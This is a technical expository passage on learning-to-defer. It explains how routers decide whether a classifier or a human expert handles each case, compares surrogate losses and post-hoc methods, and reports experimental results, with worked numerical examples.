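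If the router learns only from the cases it defers, it may never correct an underestimate of the reader's accuracy. Suppose its first estimate for group B rests on 20 of her decisions. A reader who is right 90% of the time will get 15 or fewer of them right about 4% of the time. The router would then estimate her accuracy at 75% or lower, below the model's 80%, and stop sending her group B cases, so it would never collect the decisions that could correct the estimate. An overestimate tends to get corrected, because the router keeps sending her cases and recording her mistakes.

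A router can gather human decisions it would otherwise miss by sometimes deferring a case it would normally keep. If the hospital sent the reader a random 5% of all X-rays, it would collect 35 decisions on group B after about 2,300 X-rays. Some of the X-rays sent to the reader would be group A cases that the model handles better than the reader, so the hospital would accept a few extra errors to get this information.

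Researchers call this situation bandit feedback, meaning that the system sees only the result of the option it chose. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies this situation with experts who come and go and whose strengths change over time. Its synthetic tests used six categories and three simulated experts, one of whom guessed at random.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, change what happens to the expert's answer after it arrives. Ordinary deferral uses the answer as it is, so an expert with a large but predictable error looks useless. Their system learns to correct it, using the formula

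final prediction = M + Δ(M − h)

where h is the model's own prediction, M is the expert's answer, and Δ is a correction that depends on how far apart they are. If the model predicts 15 degrees, the expert answers 19, and the expert has always read 3 degrees too high, Δ is −3 and the final prediction is 16. If the expert instead tends to double the true difference from the model's prediction, Δ is −2 and the final prediction is 17.

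The system has to choose an expert and set Δ before it requests an answer, and it sees only that expert's answer. Early on, the correction is poor, so a useful expert can seem not worth consulting. If the system stops consulting that expert, the correction specific to that expert stops improving. Montreuil and colleagues bound how much of the observed error could come from unfinished corrections, and use that bound to keep consulting experts who might still prove worthwhile.

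They compared the system with seven methods that use answers unchanged, on one synthetic dataset and three weather datasets. Its average cost, counting squared errors and fees, was the lowest on all four, by about 7% on weather data from Jena, Germany, and by between 1.5% and 3% on the others. When they raised the fee fiftyfold on the Jena data, the share of cases on which the system bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%.

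The experts were simulated sensors and trained prediction models, not people. The system also receives the true outcome after every prediction, which is realistic for temperatures but not for a mole that the model classified as benign and nobody examined again. If the expert were a person, the method would no longer be deferral in the strict sense, because a formula would alter her decision before anyone acted on it.

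### Experts who change over time

An expert's accuracy can also change after the developer has measured it. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, in which the share of healthy cases the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. To account for such changes, Mou and colleagues built a router with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. The network receives each new case together with whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case. A simpler version has a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence, such as the tenth case of the day.

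All the main experiments used simulated experts whose chance of being right depended only on the position in the sequence. For CIFAR-10, the researchers gave the simulated experts the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers, who had each labeled 200 images. As a check, they also replayed those workers' recorded answers. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for an ordinary router that ignores time and for the recurrent one.

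| Worker's accuracy during the session | Simulated, ordinary | Simulated, recurrent | Recorded, ordinary | Recorded, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a collapse | 90.4 | 93.7 | 87.7 | 91.5 |
| A short lapse, then recovery | 91.5 | 93.7 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| A late decline, then partial recovery | 93.9 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 |

The gains on recorded answers are close to the simulated ones, which is some evidence that they aren't an artifact of the simulation. The gain for the third worker is too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers per worker. These workers were also unusual, because Mou and colleagues chose them from a group of 18, out of 2,571, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of the session.

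The router learned most of this from timing. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the expert had been right, accuracy on the simulated experts fell by at most 0.36 points, because the test experts followed the same curve as the training experts. A real reader's accuracy won't drop at the same time every day. When the researchers added a temporary drop that the router hadn't seen in training, feedback helped more, but it still added at most 0.58 points when the first worker's accuracy fell by 15 points.

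The chest X-ray experiment is weaker evidence about real hospitals than it first appears. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of performance over the working week from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each draft matched the final version after senior review. They exaggerated the ups and downs and scaled the curve to the accuracy of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%. The changes were still too small to affect the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified them again until accuracy swung between 50% and 100%, a setup they describe as a stress test. With this simulated expert, the recurrent router raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. AUROC is the chance that the system scores a random X-ray with a finding higher than a random one without it.

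The gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points on tweets labeled for hate speech, with three invented accuracy curves. Mou and colleagues haven't tested the method with working clinicians or moderators, and say such testing is necessary before the method is used where the stakes are high. They also warn that an employer could use the running record of each expert's mistakes to monitor staff, and recommend using the record only to decide when to defer.

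## Training the model and the router together

Training the most accurate classifier possible and then fitting a router around it can produce a worse system than training the two together, even when the developer has the cases, the correct answers and the expert's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the cases come from two groups and the expert is always right on the larger one. The classifier is linear, so it can only separate the labels with a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two inputs), and no line works for both groups. A classifier trained by itself will probably be a compromise that suits neither. But some line does well on the smaller group, so the better system fits the classifier to that group and sends the larger one to the expert.

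An invented example shows how much this can matter. A clinic has 600 adults and 400 children, and half of each group is ill. A blood test comes back either high or low. A high result means illness in adults, while a low result means illness in children. The classifier can use only the test result, but the router can also use the patient's age. The clinic's doctor correctly diagnoses every adult and 40% of the children.

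If the developer trains the classifier alone, it learns the adults' pattern, because that gets 600 of the 1,000 patients right. It is then wrong about every child. The best a router can do is send the children to the doctor, who gets 160 of them right, for a total of 760. A classifier that learns the children's pattern gets only 400 patients right by itself, but the router can then send the adults to the doctor, who gets all 600 right, for a total of 1,000.

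### Why developers need a substitute for the system loss

Minimising the system loss would favor the children's pattern, but developers can't do this directly with gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. They calculate how the loss would change if each of the network's internal numbers moved slightly, move all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. The system loss counts wrong final answers, and a tiny change to the network usually changes no answers. The count stays flat until an answer changes, and then it jumps, so it gives developers no direction in which to move the numbers.

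Ordinary classifiers have the same problem, and developers solve it with a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the count of errors. The usual choice is cross-entropy. The network gives each label i a score gᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive outputs that add up to 1:

qᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / (sum of exp(gⱼ) over all labels j)

The loss on a case is −log q_y, where q_y is the network's output for the correct label y. The loss is 0.11 when q_y is 0.9 and 2.30 when q_y is 0.1.

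A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions the network can represent, also gives the lowest possible system loss. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to more than two labels and proved that the extended loss is not consistent. In their 2020 tests on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, a network trained with this loss learned never to defer. As the network fitted its training images, its own loss on them fell toward zero while the expert's loss did not change, so deferring would not have lowered the training loss.

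### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate treats deferral as one more label. A network for K labels gets K + 1 scores, and the softmax runs over all of them. With p for the deferral output and m for the expert's decision, the loss on one case is

−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log p

The −log q_y term rewards a high output for the correct label on every case. The other term rewards a high deferral output, but only on cases the expert got right. The system sends a new case to the expert if the deferral output is the largest, and otherwise answers with the label that has the largest output.

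To see why this is consistent, consider all the cases that look the same to the network. Let ηᵢ be the probability that label i is correct, and a the probability that the expert is right. The average loss on these cases is

−(η₁ log q₁ + … + η_K log q_K) − a log p

The outputs have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Moving a sliver of output to an option reduces the loss at a rate equal to that option's weight (ηᵢ or a) divided by its current output. At the minimum these rates must all be equal, since otherwise the network could improve by moving some output from one option to another. The outputs are therefore proportional to the weights. The weights add up to 1 + a, which gives

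qᵢ = ηᵢ / (1 + a)  and  p = a / (1 + a)

All the outputs have the same denominator, so the deferral output is the largest exactly when a is larger than every ηᵢ, which is the ideal deferral rule.

For example, suppose that of 100 similar cases, 50 have label 1, 30 have label 2 and 20 have label 3, and the expert is right on 60. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.6.

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Defer |
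|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Optimal output | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Deferral has the largest output, so the case goes to the expert. If the expert were right on only 45 of the 100, the outputs would be about 0.345 for label 1 and 0.310 for deferral, and the model would keep the case.

The same scheme can include a fee for the expert's time. In Mozannar and Sontag's more general loss, every option has a cost on each case, and an option's weight is the highest cost of any option on that case minus its own cost. With a fee of 0.15 and the expert's accuracy back at 60%, the average weights are 0.56 for label 1 and 0.51 for deferral, so the model keeps the case. The ideal rule also keeps the case, because 0.5 is greater than 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

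The method is easy to adopt because it needs only one extra output and a different loss. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag compared it with training two networks, one to predict the label and one to predict whether the expert is right. The two-network system defers when the expert's network is more confident. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a simulated expert who knows five of the ten categories, the method reached 70.1% accuracy and the two networks reached 62.3%. With the full training set, the method's lead averaged about one percentage point across a range of such experts. They attribute the larger gain on little data partly to training one network instead of two.

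Their test with answers from real people is harder to interpret. The expert's answer to each image was drawn at random from the answers of about fifty crowd workers, and was right 95.2% of the time. The surrogate's system was right 96.3% of the time and the two networks' system 95.1%, but the surrogate's system deferred 48% of the images and the two networks' system only 21%. The objective did not penalize deferring, so deferring more often was not a mistake, but a builder who pays for human answers might prefer the two networks' system despite its lower accuracy.

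### Giving less weight to cases the expert gets right

When the expert is right, the loss rewards the network both for predicting the correct label and for deferring. To adjust this balance, Mozannar and Sontag multiply −log q_y by a setting, α, on every case the expert got right. With α below 1, those cases count less in the classifier's training. With α = 0 they don't count at all, so in the invented clinic the classifier would learn the children's pattern and nothing from the adults.

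They tested this on 200 randomly generated versions of the two-group example, with a linear model and an expert who used the best possible rule for one of the groups. With α = 0, the system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one built from two separately trained linear models. With α = 0.5 or 1, it was only as accurate as the separately trained system.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that α = 1 is the only value for which the loss is provably consistent. For example, take the same three labels and an expert who is right 40% of the time whatever the correct label is. The model's best label, label 1, is right 50% of the time, so the model should keep the case. But with α = 0, the labels count only in the 60% of cases the expert gets wrong, so label 1 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and deferral has a weight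 of 0.4. The system therefore defers to an expert who is less accurate than the model, and more data would not correct this.

Values of α above 1 cause the opposite mistake. With α = 2 and an expert who is right 60% of the time, label 1 has a weight of 0.8 and deferral has a weight of 0.6, so the model keeps a case it should defer. Developers choose α by trying several values on cases they held back from training.

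### Estimates above 100%

The deferral output can send a case to the right place and still give a misleading impression of the expert. At the optimum p = a / (1 + a), so a developer who wants her estimated accuracy has to reverse the formula:

a = p / (1 − p)

A deferral output of 0.375 correctly gives an expert accuracy of 0.6. An output of 0.6 gives 1.5, or 150%. The optimal output is never above 0.5, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the softmax allows any value up to 1.

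Verma and Nalisnick checked how often this happens with a simulated CIFAR-10 expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these estimates down to 1 makes them valid probabilities, but they are still inaccurate, because a probability of 1 means the expert is always right and this expert was right at most 75% of the time. After rounding, the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, was 7.58%.

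One possible cause is that the optimal outputs look underconfident. With a perfect expert and two equally likely labels, they are 0.25 for each label and 0.5 for deferral. An output of nearly 1 for deferral would route the case just as well, and Verma and Nalisnick suggest that training may produce such solutions instead.

Routing is still correct as long as the right option has the largest output. The fault matters when someone needs the accuracy itself, for example to tell a clinic how risky its deferred cases are, or to choose which cases to defer under a cap. For instance, a system may have room for one more deferral and two candidate cases. In the first, the expert is certain to be right and the model has an 80% chance, so deferring gains 0.20. In the second, the expert has a 60% chance and the model 42%, a gain of 0.18. Even at the optimum, the deferral output exceeds the best label's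 output by 0.100 in the first case and 0.1125 in the second, so ranking by raw outputs would defer the wrong case. The developer has to convert the outputs to accuracies first, and the impossible values appear during that conversion.

### Separating the expert's accuracy from the labels

Verma and Nalisnick avoid the fault by training K + 1 yes-or-no predictors in place of a single softmax. Each label's predictor answers whether that label is correct, and the deferral predictor answers whether the expert is right. With φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)) and g_d for the deferral score, their one-vs-all loss is

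φ(g_y) + (sum of φ(−gᵢ) over the wrong labels i) + 1{m = y} · φ(g_d) + 1{m ≠ y} · φ(−g_d)

Each score becomes a probability through 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), which always lies between 0 and 1. On the worked example, the optimal outputs are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is consistent too, and on the same CIFAR-10 test its calibration error was 3.01%, less than half the softmax figure. Its weakness is that the label probabilities need not add up to 1. They also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some labels are much rarer than others.

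A second test repeated the comparison on photographs of skin lesions. The expert was another neural network, which also received information about the patient and was right 74% of the time. The one-vs-all method estimated the expert's risk of error much more accurately than the softmax method did.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that the unbounded estimates come from symmetry rather than softmax. The 2020 loss is symmetric because it treats deferral as interchangeable with the labels, even though the label probabilities add up to 1 and the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can be anything from 0 to 1. They prove that any consistent symmetric loss used in this way, including a standard one-vs-all loss, leads to unbounded estimates. Verma and Nalisnick's version of one-vs-all avoids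 this because it handles deferral differently from the labels.

Cao and colleagues therefore kept the softmax for the labels and gave deferral its own formula:

exp(g_d) / (exp(g_d) + sum of exp(gᵢ) over the labels − the largest exp(gᵢ))

If the exponentials for the three labels are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the one for deferral is 0.75, the deferral output is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Subtracting the largest label term, 0.5, ensures that the deferral output is the largest output exactly when the deferral score is the largest score. The training loss adds ordinary cross-entropy on the labels to a yes-or-no loss on whether the expert is right. This surrogate loss is also consistent.

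The table gives some of their 2023 results, in percent. The CIFAR-100 expert is simulated. It is right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 categories and guesses on the rest. The other two experts are sets of recorded human answers, one for photographs with added noise (ImageNet-16H) and one for tweets.

| Data | Measure | Softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Wrong final answers | 24.1 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
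| | Cases deferred | 39.8 | 20.2 | 7.4 |
| | Calibration error | 18.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-16H | Wrong final answers | 15.1 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| | Cases deferred | 73.6 | 78.4 | 60.5 |
| | Calibration error | 22.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 |
| Hate speech | Wrong final answers | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| | Cases deferred | 29.8 | 22.8 | 18.0 |
| | Calibration error | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Final errors differ modestly, but the expert's workload differs much more, at least on CIFAR-100. There, the system trained with the original softmax loss sent the expert five times as many images as the one trained with the asymmetric loss and still made slightly more mistakes.

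Cao and colleagues also measured error rates when the expert could take only a tenth of the cases. On CIFAR-100 with a stronger simulated expert (94% accurate on the same 60 categories), the softmax system's error rate rose from 19% to 59%, while the asymmetric system's rose from 19% to 23%. A classifier trained alongside an expert may never learn to handle the cases that the system usually defers, so a clinic that sometimes runs short of readers should test the system with few or no deferrals before relying on it.

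*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends the softmax and one-vs-all losses to several experts. The softmax version still produces unbounded estimates.

### When the model is too simple for the guarantee

The consistency guarantee applies to networks that can represent any function, and the classifier in the invented clinic can't. If its developer trains it with the softmax surrogate and α = 1, the loss includes −log q_y for every adult, even though the doctor will diagnose all of them. Because the 600 adults outnumber the 400 children, the classifier learns the adults' pattern and predicts it with 60% confidence for every patient.

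For an adult, the optimal outputs are 0.30 for the correct label, 0.20 for the wrong one and 0.50 for deferral, so the doctor takes the case. For a child, they are about 0.43 for the wrong label, 0.29 for the correct one and 0.29 for deferral, so the model keeps every child's case and labels it wrongly. The system labels 600 patients correctly, fewer than the 760 the doctor would get right alone, even though a perfect system was available. A larger sample would lead to the same result.

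In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied this failure with linear classifiers and routers. Small models like these are realistic when human decisions are expensive to collect, and developers often train only a final linear layer on top of a large existing network. The guarantee that fits this situation is realizable consistency, which means that if some classifier and router of the allowed kind would make no mistakes together, minimising the surrogate over that kind finds such a pair. The softmax and one-vs-all losses don't have this property.

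Mozannar and colleagues proposed a surrogate that does:

−2 log(q_y + 1{m = y} · p)

If the expert is wrong, only a high output for the correct label lowers the loss. If she is right, the outputs for the correct label and for deferral are added together, so the loss is equally low whether the network predicts correctly or defers. In the clinic, an adult adds almost nothing to the loss once the deferral output for that patient is close to 1. The classifier can then learn the children's pattern, and the system gets all 1,000 patients right.

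The proof requires that multiplying all the scores by any number gives another model of the allowed kind, which is true of linear models and many neural networks. If a perfect model-router pair exists, multiplying its scores by larger and larger numbers pushes the loss toward zero. However, the loss is not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest. Mozannar and colleagues report that training with this loss still reached zero training error when a perfect linear pair existed.

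### Finding the best pair exactly

Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when a perfect linear classifier and router exist, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate meaningfully below 50%, the rate of a coin toss on two labels. The proof assumes the widely believed conjecture that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different. Under the same assumption, no convex surrogate can guarantee success here. Without deferral the task is easy, since standard methods quickly find a line that separates two labels perfectly if there is one.

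The proof uses an expert who always answers 0. The system answers 1 only if the router keeps the case and the classifier answers 1, so the cases with answer 1 are those on the correct side of two lines. Computer scientists already knew that learning such a region from examples is hard. An efficient method for training every linear deferral system would also solve that problem.

Although the training problem is hard in general, it may still be solvable for a particular dataset. Mozannar and colleagues wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Commercial software can solve many such problems and prove that the answer is optimal. For each training case, r is 1 if the router defers and t is 1 if the classifier is wrong. The classifier's share of the system loss is (1 − r) · t, which isn't linear because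 it multiplies two unknowns. The researchers replaced this product with max(0, t − r), which has the same value whenever r and t are 0 or 1 and can be expressed with linear constraints.

A builder can add a constraint that limits deferrals or requires equal error rates between two groups. The solution will satisfy it exactly on the training cases but may not do so on new patients. The running time grows quickly, so the method suits moderately sized datasets and linear models.

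On synthetic data with a simulated expert, where a linear model and a linear router could together make no errors, the exact program and the new surrogate both came close to zero error on new cases. None of the six older methods did. Mozannar and colleagues then added noise, which raised the best possible error rate to 7.5%. With 1,000 cases, the error rate was 11.2% for the exact program, 17.8% for the new surrogate, and 21.4% for the softmax loss, the best of the older methods.

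The advantage was smaller on more ordinary tasks. With a small neural network on CIFAR-10 and simulated experts, the new surrogate beat the next best method by 0.8% on average. On datasets with recorded human answers, including chest X-rays, it was about as good as the best alternative. These experiments used a modified loss that mixes in ordinary cross-entropy so that the classifier also learns from cases the expert gets right. The modified loss does not have realizable consistency.

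### A loss with both guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues (2023) couldn't determine whether their surrogate was also consistent in the original sense, and left open whether any loss could have both properties. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that their surrogate does have both, as long as the penalty for deferring is just the expert's error.

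Their argument starts by rewriting the system loss. If deferring a case costs c, the loss on that case is

c · 1{the output isn't y} + (1 − c) · 1{the output is neither y nor "defer"}

The correct label costs 0, deferral costs c, and a wrong label costs c + (1 − c) = 1, exactly as before. Mao and colleagues then replaced each indicator with a smooth function Ψ of the network's outputs:

c · Ψ(q_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(q_y + p)

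With Ψ(t) = −log t and an expert cost of 0 or 1, this is the 2023 surrogate apart from the factor of 2. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, both guarantees hold for any cost between 0 and 1. They therefore also hold when the cost includes the expert's time, once the costs are rescaled to fit that range.

They also proved a limit on how far the system loss can be from its minimum when the surrogate loss is close to its own. If the network can represent any function, getting a logarithmic surrogate within 0.005 of its minimum guarantees a system loss within 0.1 of the best possible. This bound is loose, because an extra 0.1 would mean ten more wrong answers per hundred cases.

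Neither guarantee covers the usual situation in a real hospital, where the model is restricted and no perfect pair exists. Consistency assumes an unrestricted model, and realizable consistency assumes a perfect pair. Mao and colleagues give bounds for restricted models, but these contain an extra term that can stay above zero however well training goes. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which studies the same guarantees for several experts, such bounds also don't imply realizable consistency.

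The 2024 experiments used recorded human answers on three datasets. Each entry below gives the percentage of correct final answers, followed by the percentage of cases the model kept.

| Loss | Hate speech | COMPAS | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (2020) | 91.6 (45) | 66.3 (55) | 96.3 (64) |
| One-vs-all (2022) | 92.2 (59) | 66.3 (53) | 96.3 (68) |
| Realizable surrogate (2023) | 91.8 (55) | 66.0 (70) | 96.6 (67) |
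| Ψ(t) = 1 − t (2024) | 92.0 (53) | 66.8 (55) | 96.6 (77) |

The accuracies in each column are within a point of each other. The figures are averages of only three runs, and on COMPAS the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2.3 points, so the table doesn't show which method is most accurate. The share of cases deferred to people is again the more useful comparison. On CIFAR-10, the softmax loss deferred 36% of the images and the 2024 loss 23%, with about the same accuracy.

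Researchers still use the older losses despite the newer guarantees. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) presents the softmax and one-vs-all surrogates as the main results for a single expert, and Mou and colleagues started from the softmax loss to build their router for experts whose accuracy changes. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) instead drops the extra deferral labels and uses a loss for several experts that separates predicting the label from judging the experts.

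## Adding a router to a model that stays fixed

The losses in the previous section train the classifier along with the router, so the developer must be able to change the classifier, which often isn't possible. Cortes and colleagues point out that retraining a large model can cost too much, and that its maker may have trained it on private data and released only the finished model. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may get only its outputs. Even a hospital with full access may be using a version that a regulator approved, and a retrained one would probably need a new review.

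Two-stage training trains only the router and is meant for models that stay fixed. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* shows that the best rule for a fixed model is the ideal rule described earlier, except that the router compares the expert with this particular model, which may be less accurate than the best possible classifier.

### The simplest procedure

The developer needs cases that each have a recorded correct answer and expert decision. These cases shouldn't come from the model's training data, because models usually do better on their training cases than on new ones.

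1. Calibrate the model's confidence. One common method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by a single number before the softmax. The developer picks the number that makes the probabilities fit the observed outcomes best.
2. Fit a second model that predicts whether the expert will be right. Its inputs can include anything the system knows before routing, such as whether an older scan exists.
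3. For each new case, subtract the model's confidence from the expert's predicted accuracy, and defer if the difference is above a threshold.
4. Choose the threshold on a further set of cases, by computing the system loss at many values and keeping the best one that respects any cap on deferrals.

If the estimates were perfect, the threshold would equal the fee, but in practice they contain errors. Suppose the model in the invented hospital reports a confidence of 0.92 on every group B X-ray but is right on only 80% of them. The reader is right on 90%, so the reader's accuracy minus the model's confidence is −0.02, and a router with a threshold of zero keeps all 300. Calibration lowers the confidence to 0.80, which raises the difference to 0.10, and the router defers them all. Step 4 can correct for a confidence that is too high by the same amount on every case, but not for an error that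 varies from case to case.

### When a calibrated confidence misleads

Calibration alone may not be enough. In the invented clinic, the classifier trained alone is right for every adult and wrong for every child. Its only input is the blood test, so after calibration its confidence is 60% for every patient, which is correct on average. A router that compares this with the doctor's 40% accuracy on children assigns the children to the model. The system then diagnoses 600 patients correctly, instead of the 760 it would if the doctor diagnosed the children.

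The second model knew the patient's age and the confidence didn't. A developer can fix this by predicting the classifier's correctness from the same inputs as the doctor's, or by training the router on the comparison itself. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a loss for the second option:

1{h(x) ≠ y} · φ(r(x)) + (c + 1{m ≠ y}) · φ(−r(x))

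Here r(x) is a score, and the system defers when it is positive. The function φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)) is the one from the one-vs-all loss, which is close to zero when t is large and grows as t falls. The first term is active when the frozen model is wrong, and it shrinks as the score rises. The second term is the price of deferring, the fee c plus 1 if the expert is wrong, and it shrinks as the score falls. With a fee of 0.05, the four possible outcomes have these weights:

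| Model | Expert | Weight toward deferring | Weight toward keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | 0.05 |
| right | wrong | 0 | 1.05 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 0.05 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 1.05 |

At the minimum, the score converted to a probability equals

model's error rate / (model's error rate + expert's error rate + fee)

and the system defers when this is above one half. For group B that is 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57, so the reader gets the X-rays. At a fee of 0.15 it is 0.44 and the model keeps them. For the children in the clinic, with no fee, it is 1 / 1.6 = 0.63, so they go to the doctor.

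With no fee, an X-ray that both the model and the reader get right has no weight, and one that both get wrong has equal weight for deferring and for not deferring. The router therefore learns which to choose only from X-rays that exactly one of them gets right. In group B, the model makes 60 errors and the reader makes 30, so there are between 30 and 90 such X-rays among the 300, depending on how many errors they share.

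### The two-stage surrogate

Cortes and colleagues credit Mao and others with introducing the general two-stage framework in 2023. All the decision-makers are fixed, each has a cost on each case, and the developer learns only which one to choose. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, write out a standard softmax surrogate for this setting. With the model and one person as the two options, it becomes

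−(C − c₀) · log q₀ − (C − c₁) · log q₁

The router has two outputs that add up to 1, q₀ for keeping the case and q₁ for deferring it. The model's penalty, c₀, is 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise. The person's penalty, c₁, is the fee, plus 1 if the person is wrong. C is the largest possible penalty, which here is 1 plus the fee. Each option's weight is C minus its penalty, so options with lower penalties get larger outputs.

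On group B with a fee of 0.05, the average weights are 0.85 for keeping and 0.90 for deferring, so the best deferral output is 0.90 / 1.75 = 0.51. Narasimhan and colleagues' loss gave 0.57. Minimizing either loss always leads to the better option, but a smaller error is enough to reverse the decision when the best output is 0.51.

The surrogate is consistent. If its average is within ε of the minimum, the system loss is within 2√(Cε) of the lowest any router could achieve with these fixed decision-makers. The clinic's 760 would satisfy this guarantee, since no router can do better with that classifier.

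### Changing the fee later

A router trained with a fee in its loss is suited only to that fee. If the hospital hires a second reader and expert time becomes less scarce, the fee falls and the developer has to retrain the router. Narasimhan and colleagues' other estimator avoids this by keeping the fee out of training. The developer estimates the label probabilities and the expert's accuracy once. The router can then use any fee, deferring when the highest label probability is below the expert's accuracy minus the fee. Errors in the estimates carry over to the decisions. For example, if the estimate of the expert's accuracy is off by 0.02 on average, this can raise the system loss by at most 0.04 under their bound.

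If a model has already been trained with the softmax surrogate, a fee can't simply be subtracted from its deferral output, because its outputs aren't probabilities of being right. The *Supplementary material for "Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert"* gives the corrected rule, which is to defer when the largest label output is below (1 + c)p − c, where c is the fee and p is the deferral output. In the earlier example with three labels, true accuracies of 0.5 for label 1 and 0.6 for the expert produced outputs of 0.3125 for label 1 and 0.375 for deferral. With a fee of 0.08, deferring is still worthwhile, because the expert's accuracy minus the fee is 0.52, which is above 0.5. The corrected rule compares 0.3125 with 0.325 and defers. Subtracting the fee directly from the deferral output gives 0.295, which is below 0.3125, so the system wrongly keeps the case.

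*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* defines two reweighted versions of the data, one favoring cases the model gets right and one favoring cases the expert gets right. In the main variant, a wrong answer multiplies a case's weight by exp(−1/γ), with γ set by the developer. The router estimates the ratio of the first weight to the second and defers when it falls below a threshold. With γ = 1, and ignoring a constant that can be folded into the threshold, the ratio is 1.02 for group A, 0.93 for B and 1.04 for C, so B is the first group to go to the reader. Moving the threshold changes the deferral rate, again without retraining. The paper reports that performance held up across deferral rates, and that the method was competitive with standard baselines and less sensitive to corrupted data.

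### Underfitting

Narasimhan and colleagues had a second reason for keeping the fee out of training, which matters even to developers who are free to retrain. They found that joint training with a fee can make the classifier underfit, meaning that it does badly even on the cases it was trained on.

The cause is that the softmax surrogate weights each option by how far its cost falls below the highest cost on the case. When the expert is wrong, deferring costs 1 + c and is the most expensive option. A wrong label costs only 1, so it gets a weight of c, and the loss rewards the network for giving some output to every wrong label. Machine-learning researchers call this label smoothing, and in small doses they use it deliberately. Here the dose grows with the number of labels K. If the correct label is certain and the expert is always wrong, the best output is (1 + c) / (1 + Kc) for the correct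 label and c / (1 + Kc) for each of the others. With a fee of 0.15:

| Number of labels | Correct label | Each wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The correct label still has the largest output, so the loss remains consistent. But with 1,000 labels the margin is less than 0.01, and a network trained on limited data can easily mix up two labels. Narasimhan and colleagues analyzed a version of the loss in which the margin is this small on every case. In Mozannar and Sontag's original version, it is this small only on cases the expert gets wrong. The one-vs-all loss has the same problem once it includes a fee.

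They demonstrated the effect on CIFAR-100, with a small network as the model and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the fee, the small network's accuracy fell even on its training images. This is a problem because the system rarely defers when the fee is high, so that is when it depends most on the small network.

Their comparison of methods used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The experts were networks trained on only some of the labels, such as the dogs in ImageNet. Both of their estimators beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, and the gains were clearest when few cases went to the expert. When the fee for deferring was high, the joint losses did worse than the small network trained in the ordinary way without deferral. Adjusting the threshold worked slightly better than training a separate router on these images. On synthetic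 data with a linear classifier, the separate router worked better because the linear model couldn't estimate the label probabilities well. These 2022 experiments used no human experts, so they are better evidence about the losses than about how much a hospital would gain.

*Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative to two-stage training. It keeps joint training but proposes a consistent loss that removes the smoothing by using the network's own predictions partway through training.

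Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that underfitting also occurs with several experts in systems with no fee, where the matter had seemed settled. Each expert's accuracy adds to the total that the outputs share. In the three-label example, label 1 leads label 2 by 0.125 with one expert who is right 60% of the time, but by only 0.034 with eight such experts, even though the labels are no harder to tell apart. In their ImageNet test, adding experts who each specialized in a few dog breeds lowered the whole system's accuracy.

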